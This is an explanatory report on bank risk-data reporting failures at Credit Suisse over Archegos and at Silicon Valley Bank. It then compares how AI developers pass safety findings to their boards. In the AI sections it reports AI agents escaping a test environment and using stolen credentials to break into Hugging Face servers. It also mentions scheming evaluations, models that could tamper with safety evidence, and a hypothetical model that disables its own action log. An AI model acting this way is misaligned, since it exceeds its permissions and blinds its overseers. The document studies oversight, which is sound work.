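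Weak sanctions would explain why boards did not make the work a priority. Suppose Veldmark's bank needs to spend EUR 300m on its data and money costs it 5% a year. Putting the project off for a year then saves EUR 15m. If the only consequence is a letter, waiting is cheaper unless the board expects better data to bring in or save more than that. If the supervisor imposes a capital add-on of EUR 400m, and capital costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the add-on costs EUR 24m a year, which is more than the delay saves. But delaying a EUR 600m project for a year would save EUR 30m, so the same add-on would be too small to outweigh the saving.

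The timing fits this explanation. Most banks missed the 2016 deadline and received letters, then repeatedly postponed the dates by which they expected to comply. But the evidence is inconclusive, because supervisors used severe measures too rarely for anyone to compare banks that faced them with banks that did not. Sanctions might also have made things worse by encouraging banks to hide faults.

The banks' strongest defence is that the standard is vague and its scope kept growing. Supervisors do not set a threshold for what is material, and the 2016 assessment showed that banks struggled to define thresholds that supervisors would accept. The following year the Committee found that some banks started from a list of critical reports drawn up by their managers, some from a share of risk-weighted assets, and some from the risks identified in their own assessment of how much capital they need.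 Some supervisors had also told banks that their first projects were too narrow, and some refined their expectations as they gained experience.

Banks chose some of this growth themselves. Many extended their programmes to financial reports, reports to regulators, and plans for winding the bank up in a crisis, because the same data feed all of them. This makes sense for the banks, but it delays completion of the whole programme. In 2018 and 2020 the Committee in effect asked for the wider scope when it urged banks to consider how the work would benefit such projects, and in 2023 it listed that scope among the causes of delay.

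The vague standard and its wider scope explain well why a bank would lose a rating of 4, and they probably account for much of the gap between "largely" and "fully" compliant. They are a poor explanation for a 2, which means that significant work remains, or for the bank that fell to 1 on governance. They also don't excuse a bank for not knowing who owns its client data, because the 2013 text already called on banks to assign responsibility for the ownership and quality of risk data. Budgets and weak pressure probably explain more of the lowest ratings.

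Before 2016 some people in the industry also objected to any fixed deadline. An industry speaker named Bottega predicted in Markets Media that pressure to finish by a certain date would produce short-term fixes with "a very thin veneer" and no change inside the banks. Later findings partly support his prediction. In 2018 the Committee listed plugging gaps one at a time as a common fault of badly run programmes, and by 2020 some banks had replaced such fixes with thorough repairs, which take longer.

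But the experience of the largely domestic banks, which had later deadlines, doesn't suggest that more time would have solved the problem. When supervisors compared notes in 2018, these banks seemed to face the same obstacles as the G-SIBs, including complex old systems and boards unaware of the limits of their reports. The Basel Committee reported that they had made some progress, but part of its information came from the banks' self-assessments, which it warned could be overly optimistic.

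## Whether better risk reporting prevents losses

Supervisors have pressed banks to meet the Principles for more than a decade, on the assumption that better reports lead to better decisions. That assumption can fail if the data are wrong, if the report never reaches anyone with the authority to act, or if the people who read it do nothing. Official inquiries into two large losses show which of these failures occurred, and researchers have compared risk controls with later losses across many banks.

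### The limits that Archegos broke

Archegos Capital Management, the investor Bill Hwang's family office, managed private wealth much as a hedge fund would. In March 2021 it defaulted on its obligations to several banks, and Credit Suisse, a Swiss G-SIB, lost about $5.5bn. The law firm Paul, Weiss, hired by a special committee of the bank's directors, wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The firm held more than 80 interviews with current and former staff and collected more than 10 million documents and other records.

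Archegos bet on shares through swaps. Credit Suisse paid it any gains on an agreed block of shares, and Archegos paid the bank any losses. The bank held shares to cover its side of the bet, so if prices fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank bore the loss. A deposit from Archegos, called margin, was supposed to absorb that loss. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so a $7.50 deposit on $100 of shares would cover only 3.75% of their value if the price doubled.

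The bank set two limits for Archegos. One was on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The other was on the estimated loss in a stress scenario such as a market crash.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200m | $20m |
| 16 July 2020 | Stress scenario | More than $600m | $250m |
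| 22 July 2020 | Stress scenario | $828m | $250m |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Almost $530m | $20m |
| 1 September 2020 | Milder stress scenario | Almost $500m | $250m |

The apparent improvement in September came from a change in the test. The risk department had replaced a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash" with one called "Bad Week" at the business side's request. Archegos still exceeded the limit, and did so virtually every week until it defaulted. In February 2021 the bank raised the limits to $50m and $500m, although it had just lowered Archegos's credit rating to a level at which its own guidance capped potential exposure at $10m.

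### Who knew about the breaches

Weekly risk reports on Archegos and a few other large clients went to the head of equities and the two co-heads of Prime Services, the unit that dealt with hedge funds. Both co-heads later said they had not been familiar with Archegos, although it was one of the unit's ten largest clients. The credit analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that Prime Services' own risk team was short of reliable staff and run by a salesperson. When the analyst and his supervisor raised their concerns with that team, it said it was making progress.

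A committee of senior managers at Credit Suisse discussed Archegos on 29 September 2020. The bank had created the committee after losing $214m on another fund, Malachite, that March. Members heard that the business and the risk department had already agreed on what to do about the breaches. The committee set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

On 8 March 2021 the committee learned that Archegos had about $21bn of swaps with the bank, while the next largest client had $5bn. It decided that staff should move Archegos to margin that rises with risk, and should ask for $250m if the client had not responded by the middle of the following week. The bank's own proposal to Archegos would have required about $1.3bn, and the rules that already applied to the client's other account would have required about $3bn. Nobody who attended could remember where the $250m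 came from, and the bank never collected it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4bn in gains that the client was entitled to withdraw. It did not use its right to demand a larger deposit at three days' notice.

Under the committee's rules, a case went to more senior executives only if members disagreed. They agreed about Archegos, so the case went no further. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, after the client had said it could not pay what it would owe the next day. The board's papers mentioned Archegos once, in December 2020, among many other clients on crowded slides on page 47 of the appendices to the group risk report. The minutes record no discussion of it.

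### Missing data and ignored data

Credit Suisse's risk data had faults. Committees received figures four to six weeks old. A meeting on 7 January 2021, for example, used figures for the end of November. The credit risk department could see only the total value of a client's positions in its systems, and had to ask the business to run any special stress test. The standard scenarios assumed that the whole market would fall together. Archegos had bet heavily on a few shares and partly offset this with bets against market indices, so its portfolio looked safer in those scenarios than it was.

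Staff had also stopped trusting the figures for potential exposure after the bank changed its model in January 2020. When the model showed a breach, they first spent a long time checking whether the number was right. Bad data thus gave them a reason to discount a correct warning. Their distrust was partly justified, since the model put potential exposure near zero three weeks before the default.

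The lawyers still concluded that the tools and data were "unquestionably sufficient" to show how urgently the bank had to reduce the risk. Staff considered the stress scenario the more meaningful measure, and in July 2020 it showed exposure at more than three times the limit. The business expected $40m of revenue from the client in 2021 and did not want to upset it. The client had brought in $16m in 2020, and the bank eventually lost more than 340 times that amount.

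Credit Suisse's risk staff had learned that the other banks asked Archegos for larger deposits and adjusted them as its risks changed. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses, which suggests that a bank's terms and how quickly it exited mattered more than its data. But Nomura lost about $2.9bn, so adjusting deposits to risk did not always prevent large losses.

In its 2023 review, the Basel Committee listed Archegos among recent stress events and called such events a "stark reminder" that banks need to manage their risk data well. Poor risk data explains only part of the failure at Credit Suisse. With fresher figures, its committees would have seen how fast the positions were growing, but managers who had current figures did not act on them.

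The lawyers declined to estimate whether earlier action would have reduced the loss. Archegos's positions at the bank grew from $9.5bn at the start of September 2020 to about $27bn on 23 March 2021, so a board that heard about the breaches in September could have acted when the portfolio was about a third of its final size. It is impossible to know whether directors would have risked losing the client.

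The finding that nobody told the board also suits the directors who commissioned the inquiry, although the board papers and minutes support it. A trade press article, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, points out that the lawyers did not discuss American rules for swap dealers, which already required the board or chief executive of the unit concerned to review quarterly reports on risk exposure. It is not known who was responsible for those reports at Credit Suisse, but the rules were in force and did not prevent the loss.

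### Silicon Valley Bank and the measure its board left out

Silicon Valley Bank in California failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company, which had about $212bn of assets, was not a G-SIB, so the Principles were not aimed at it. The bank took deposits from technology companies and their investors, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

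Banks measure interest rate risk by how a change in rates would affect their interest income, usually over the next year, and how it would affect the economic value of equity, which is the value today of what the bank owns minus what it owes. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, shows that the board's statement of risk appetite covered only income, and only under a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over a year. The directors had therefore set no limit on the loss of economic value, which hurt the bank more than the loss of income and contributed to its failure.

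The bank had a limit for economic value and had breached it on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee received reports of these breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The bank's policy did not specify how staff should report a prolonged breach.

In April 2022 managers dealt with the breaches by assuming, based on a consultant's study and their own analysis, that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. A hypothetical bank with $100bn of assets, $92bn of deposits and $8bn of equity shows the effect of this change. Its limit is a 20% loss of equity value if rates rise by one percentage point. As a rule of thumb, such a rise cuts the value of a fixed payment by about 1% for each year until it is due. The assets have an average term of five years, so they lose about 5%. The deposits pay little interest, and the longer they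 stay, the more a rate rise reduces the present value of what the bank owes on them.

| How long depositors stay, on average | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Loss | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.00bn | $2.76bn | $2.24bn | 28% |
| 4 years | $5.00bn | $3.68bn | $1.32bn | 16.5% |
| They leave at once | $5.00bn | None | $5.00bn | 62.5% |

A bank can get back inside its interest-rate risk limit without selling bonds by assuming that deposits will stay for four years instead of three. This assumption is very hard to check until depositors start to leave. Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind, which the Federal Reserve considered poorly supported because the bank's deposits had grown quickly and there was little history to go on. As rates kept rising, depositors moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, and the bank broke its limit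 again.

Managers had meanwhile increased the real risk. Between March and July 2022 they removed the hedges that protected the bank's income against rising rates, because they were more worried that rates would fall. From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a sudden loss of funding. Managers slowly added funding capacity and again switched to milder assumptions. According to the Federal Reserve, their updates to the board did not properly highlight the funding problem until November 2022. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

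Outsiders also lost access to the measure. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that the bank had published its sensitivity to changes in economic value for ten years, but left it out of its last annual report, dated 24 February 2023, without explanation.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21bn of securities at a loss of $1.8bn after tax and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100bn more on 10 March. The state regulator closed the bank that day.

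Better reporting to the full board might have led directors to keep the hedges, or to buy shorter-term securities while the losses were small. By March 2023 a report would have come too late to help. It's also doubtful that more information would have been enough, because the people who already had it did little. The board's risk committee and the bank's supervisors both knew about the breaches. A Federal Reserve internal report covering the last quarter of 2021 recorded that the bank was over its limit for economic value. Examiners noticed problems in three yearly examinations in a row but raised them only in advisory notes or conversation. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

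The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, but its account is more credible because it was hard on its own supervisors. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a second inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, also found that managers had emphasised growth without building the controls that growth required.

### What comparisons across banks show

Inquiries start from a disaster, so they cannot show how many banks with equally poor reporting came to no harm. For that, researchers compare many banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups that held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. From annual filings they built an index of how strong and independent each group's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009. It combines six facts:

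- whether the group has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

The study's main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly a typical difference between banks) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce a 4.7% loss to about 4.4%. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%, which would bring the same loss down to about 4.1%.

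The differences were more striking during the crisis. Banks with a pre-crisis score one standard deviation higher had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Their return on assets was also higher, by 89% of the average for those two years. That percentage is large partly because the crisis had made the average so low, and the researchers advise caution about the size of the crisis results.

A bank with cautious owners may both hire a powerful chief risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer is not the reason for the lower risk. Some of the study's own results suggest this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores in the following years and did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks, as if their habits were fixed. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed habits, but not the effect of a new,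 more cautious chief executive who changes everything at once. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their findings, but they also said the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

Banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this result was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. Their sample came from the largest banks at the end of 2007, so it left out any bank that had failed or been taken over before then.

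A second line of research looks at information technology. *The importance of technology in banking during a crisis* (Pierri and Timmer, 2021) found that American banks with one standard deviation more technology before the crisis had 10% fewer bad loans during it. Pierri and Timmer used data on banks' equipment and on executives' backgrounds in technology. Well-run banks might both buy more computers and lend more carefully, so they also used the historical location of technical schools, which made it easier for some banks to adopt technology. This isolates the effect of technology only if the schools affected bad loans in no other way, but they could have done so, for instance by strengthening the local economy.

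In a later version of the paper, Pierri and Timmer (2022) attribute the result to better screening of borrowers and find no evidence that banks with more technology had merely passed their poor loans on to others. This supports the idea that good data reduce losses when loan officers use them to make lending decisions, but it does not show that a faster or clearer report to the board has the same effect.

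Neither study tests the Principles, because both use data from before the Principles existed. A bank with a well-paid chief risk officer would score highly on Ellul and Yerramilli's index even if its committees received figures as old as those at Credit Suisse. Only supervisors could test the Principles directly, by comparing banks' unpublished grades with their later losses.

### What compliance costs and what it saves

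The ECB says that improving data takes a large investment but gives no amount. It also says banks rarely record losses from poor data systematically, so they may underestimate them. It lists three ways such losses arise: a bank cannot work out its exposure to a group of clients in a crisis, miscalculates an important indicator, or checks its limits poorly. For the wider economic benefits, including higher revenue and profit, it refers to publications by Deloitte and McKinsey, another consultancy that sells help with this work.

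Banks find losses from poor data hard to record because they usually have several causes. Credit Suisse could record its $5.5bn loss as the result of a client's default. To record a loss from poor data, it would have had to estimate how much less it would have lost with more up-to-date figures. Its own lawyers would not estimate even the effect of acting earlier.

A bank can still work out how far its data project must reduce the chance of a loss to be worthwhile. The project at Veldmark's bank costs EUR 15m a year to finance. If poor data could one day cost the bank EUR 2bn, the project pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that loss by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.25%. This leaves out running costs, which raise the threshold, and savings on manual work, which lower it.

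An effect of that size could justify the expense without being detectable in the loss record. If 30 banks each had a 2% chance of such a loss every year, they would suffer about six in ten years. At 1.25% they would suffer about four, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The lack of visible results is therefore weak evidence against the standard. Nobody can demonstrate its value by counting losses either, so banks that spend money on it have to rely partly on judgement.

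### Which failures a reporting rule can fix

Reporting rules work best against figures that are late, wrong or incomplete. A bank can give its committees papers that are a few days old instead of six weeks old, let its risk department see individual positions, and identify each client by a single code. The Principles address these faults more directly than any others, and might well have helped Credit Suisse's risk staff win arguments they lost.

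Rules that leave managers no choice about passing on a warning can also ensure that it reaches someone senior. Credit Suisse's committee did not have to escalate Archegos as long as its members agreed. After the loss, the bank began to introduce a procedure for large breaches of the potential exposure limit. If staff have not fixed such a breach within five days, it goes to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee. Under that rule, the breaches of April 2020 would have reached directors almost a year before the default.

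Changed assumptions are harder to deal with. A rule can require managers to show the old and new figures side by side for a year, with the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it. Credit Suisse's directors would then have seen both the "Severe Equity Crash" and the "Bad Week" figures. At Silicon Valley Bank, the comparison would have shown the full board that measured risk had fallen only because the assumptions had changed, but the board would first have had to ask for the measure of economic value. Even with both figures, directors can accept a bad assumption if a consultant has endorsed it.

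Some of the information a bank needs is held outside it. Archegos did not tell its banks until 25 March 2021 that its positions totalled $120bn, and the lawyers thought it had probably deceived Credit Suisse about their extent. Better systems inside one bank could not have produced that total. Staff could only have passed on what they knew, which was that Archegos held similar positions elsewhere.

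Reporting rules help least when people have the right figures but prefer not to act. Preventing losses then takes enforced limits, pay that falls when staff ignore them, or a supervisor who intervenes. Credit Suisse dismissed nine people and imposed about $70m in penalties, but only after its loss on Archegos. In the two weeks before Archegos defaulted, the bank let it add another $1.48bn of bets on rising shares, even as it ignored the bank's requests. A system that refused new trades from any client over its limit would have blocked those bets, whether or not anyone had read the risk report.

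## How AI developers report safety findings to their leaders and boards

Warnings about Archegos circulated at Credit Suisse for months before the group's chief risk officer heard of the client. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can fail in the same way. Its directors cannot test a model themselves, just as a bank's directors cannot check the positions in its trading system. AI developers have no equivalent of the Principles, so as of late 2026 each mostly follows its own rules, along with a few requirements from the EU and California.

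Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish a safety framework, a policy on the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. The frameworks also describe who is told the results, some in much more detail than others.

### Where safety findings come from

A safety finding is any result that bears on whether a model could cause serious harm. Many come from tests before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), staff decide in advance which scores on automated tests suggest that a model has become dangerous, then run the tests. They can follow up with "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory biology studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

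OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A bank's exposure figure can be wrong in either direction, but a test of dangerous abilities is more likely to understate them. A director who reads that a model failed such a test therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, its internal report had stated these limits. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated the model.

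Staff also watch models at work. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The incident became public in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

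A company may learn of such an event in several ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees, user feedback, and notice from regulators or the press. Outside evaluators are another source. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, and METR, an independent nonprofit, tested its ability to work autonomously and do AI research, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

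Staff also notice things that tests don't cover, and Anthropic describes three channels for raising them: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety commitments.

AI developers also face a problem with no close equivalent in banking, because an AI model might change the records of its own risk, which a loan cannot do. Developers use their models heavily for their own research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that such models could have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence that staff use to judge the models' safety. Anthropic expects that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and writes that assessors should then consider carefully whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence.

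### Who writes the summary and who decides

Suppose testers at two companies each ask their company's new model to repair a program. At both companies, the model switches off the log of its own actions in 4 of 500 runs. Both companies plan to release their models in three weeks.

Anthropic puts safety findings in a Risk Report, which covers all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. For each type of danger, staff set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company's own specialists draft the report, then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They decide whether the assessment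 is adequate and whether to go ahead.

Sending the comments with the report is a good safeguard. If a colleague wrote that 500 runs were too few to judge how often the model hides its actions, the chief executive sees that objection even if the final text plays it down. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. At Credit Suisse, a case went to more senior executives only when committee members disagreed, so a rule for disagreement can matter a great deal.

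The officer also carries out the policy, approves releases and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy, and these roles can conflict. The chief risk officers who run their bank's data rules and manage the people who validate them are in a similar position. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a director.

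At OpenAI, the reporting process depends on the type of danger. The company formally tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that undermines its safeguards falls into a "research category", for which OpenAI is still developing tests, so the four runs would not trigger the formal process by themselves. But if the model also reached the "High" level of ability in, say, cyberattacks, staff would have to write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and what the report's limitations are. The finding would belong in that report because a model hiding its actions is one way such harm could happen.

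That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from different parts of the company, along with a Capabilities Report on the test results. The framework does not name the staff who write either report. The group recommends a course of action, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI explains this by saying that the group has no power to "filibuster".

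This makes one person clearly responsible for each release, and no panel can block a decision by failing to meet. But the group's independence depends on the leaders whose plans it examines. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out that a leader had overruled the group.

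It is also uncertain who does this work now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In August OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of its framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it still used the current framework's thresholds in *Path to Astra*, where it rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level.

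OpenAI has since proposed that reports should come earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain large training runs. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents escaped during a test, so a report written just before a public release would have come too late.

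Google DeepMind's internal Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April.

### What reaches the directors, and when

Anthropic's directors normally receive a Risk Report, along with the decision and the staff comments, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The directors can object, but the policy does not usually require their consent.

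The board and the Trust must both approve the report only if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same risk. It is sensible to involve directors here, since managers under commercial pressure could use the argument to justify almost anything. But managers need no approval if they conclude, even mistakenly, that the model is safe enough in its own right.

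Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each may describe the company's position up to 30 days earlier. The latest full assessment could therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears. AI models change faster than most loan books, so a quarterly or half-yearly report is a weak basis for overseeing a particular release.

Anthropic reduces the problem by publishing a separate analysis of a model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that it uses only internally, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The model that switched off its log might meet neither test, because it could be no more capable than its predecessor and still behave worse. The policy would then guarantee only that directors see the finding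 in the next regular report, though the officer could tell them sooner.

Complaints from staff reach the board faster. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. The unsubstantiated reports are useful because ten similar complaints may reveal a problem that no single investigation confirmed.

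AI developers can change the deadlines they set for themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that rushed ones would be worse. That is a reasonable explanation for a small lapse, which the company disclosed, but a bank that missed its supervisor's deadline could not have extended the deadline itself.

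OpenAI's framework has no such schedule. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", may review decisions and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) earlier described the committee as overseeing major releases, with authority to delay one until it was satisfied about safety. These powers are stronger than those Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. But OpenAI does not promise the committee a copy of the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report before each release, so the committee, like bank directors who define their own reports, has to know what to ask for.

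The quality of this information also matters legally. When OpenAI changed its corporate form, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Directors can meet this requirement only for decisions that are brought to them.

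OpenAI also has a board in Ireland. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee risks for EU purposes, while a different company in the group is responsible for compliance with Californian law. Major changes to the governance framework go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same advisory group and chief executive appear to handle release decisions for the whole company, so the Irish directors presumably depend on information from headquarters. The bank that lent to Veldmark had the opposite problem, because its subsidiaries held facts that headquarters lacked.

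Google communicates with its directors mainly through the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Directors on the council can question executives directly, without waiting for a written report. The other directors rely on what their colleagues tell them, as Australian directors did when they missed a closed committee session at which nobody took minutes.

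### Who checks the findings independently

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they make it compulsory in few cases. It must commission a full review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that accompanies a doubling of the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, which may matter more in practice.

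The reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their opinion, including any disagreement. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. Directors may therefore wait more than five weeks for an independent opinion on a report they already have. Anthropic says it is working toward finishing the review before the board sees the report.

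About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check whether it has followed its own procedures. They do not judge the substance, so they could confirm that the right people approved the report on the four runs without asking whether 500 runs were enough.

OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. If it decides that a model needs deeper testing, it works with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may also seek independent expert opinions. Google DeepMind says it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". These arrangements can produce serious scrutiny, as METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face incident shows, but they also let a company decide not to call in an evaluator.

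In the table, "not stated" marks points that OpenAI's framework does not address, and "unclear" marks points that Google's description of its forum and council does not settle.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary | Its own specialists | Not stated | Unclear |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Launch Review forum |
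| What reaches directors | The Risk Report, the decision and staff comments, normally after the decision | Reports that the Safety and Security Committee demands | Some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council. Written reports are unclear. |
| How often | Every three to six months, with quarterly updates on staff complaints | Not stated | Unclear |
| Who checks independently | Outside reviewers in a few cases or at the Trust's request, and a yearly outside check of procedure | Outside experts, if OpenAI or its advisory group asks for them | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |

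None of these documents describes a test of the reporting route. OpenAI's 2025 revision gave lower priority to safety drills because the company preferred to keep attacking its models to look for weaknesses. Those attacks show whether the safeguards work, but they don't test whether the right person would have the facts by the next morning, as a bank's reporting drill does.

### What the law requires inside the company

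The EU's rules for AI developers are the closest to those for banks. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. The code's Safety and Security chapter divides responsibilities inside the company into overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance (checking that the whole system works).

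A company can meet the section's requirements by giving oversight to a committee of directors or another suitable independent body. Senior people who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, who must not also run those activities, supports and monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance to the directors or the independent body. This structure is close to the banks' three lines of defence with a board above them.

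The chapter gives directors a right to assurance but doesn't specify how often they must receive reports or what the reports must contain. A developer could comply with one thorough report a year or a short one each month. The code also lets companies choose a structure that suits them, so OpenAI can give oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to AI developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies must have a channel for certain employees to report anonymously a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Anyone who files a report must get a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers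 and directors, except that a report does not go to anyone accused in it.

The provision requires the channel only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It gives a product engineer who notices the missing logs no right to use the channel, although a company may open its channel to all staff, as Anthropic does.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months by default. The act does not require a company to give the summary to its directors, so state officials could know more about a risk than the directors do unless the company sends them the summary too. The act also requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes its internal governance, but it lets the company decide what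 that governance is.

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's more closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it relies on published frameworks, but it has no comparable staff channel. Its strongest effect on internal reporting may come from its deadline for external reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

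A company can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline only if the engineer who sees the incident can quickly reach the people who decide whether the law covers it. Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff assess the severity of a possible incident, notify the "appropriate internal teams", find the root cause and check whether the law requires a report. The public description of the plan does not cover when directors learn of an incident.

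### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further detail, according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

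The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no more details. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

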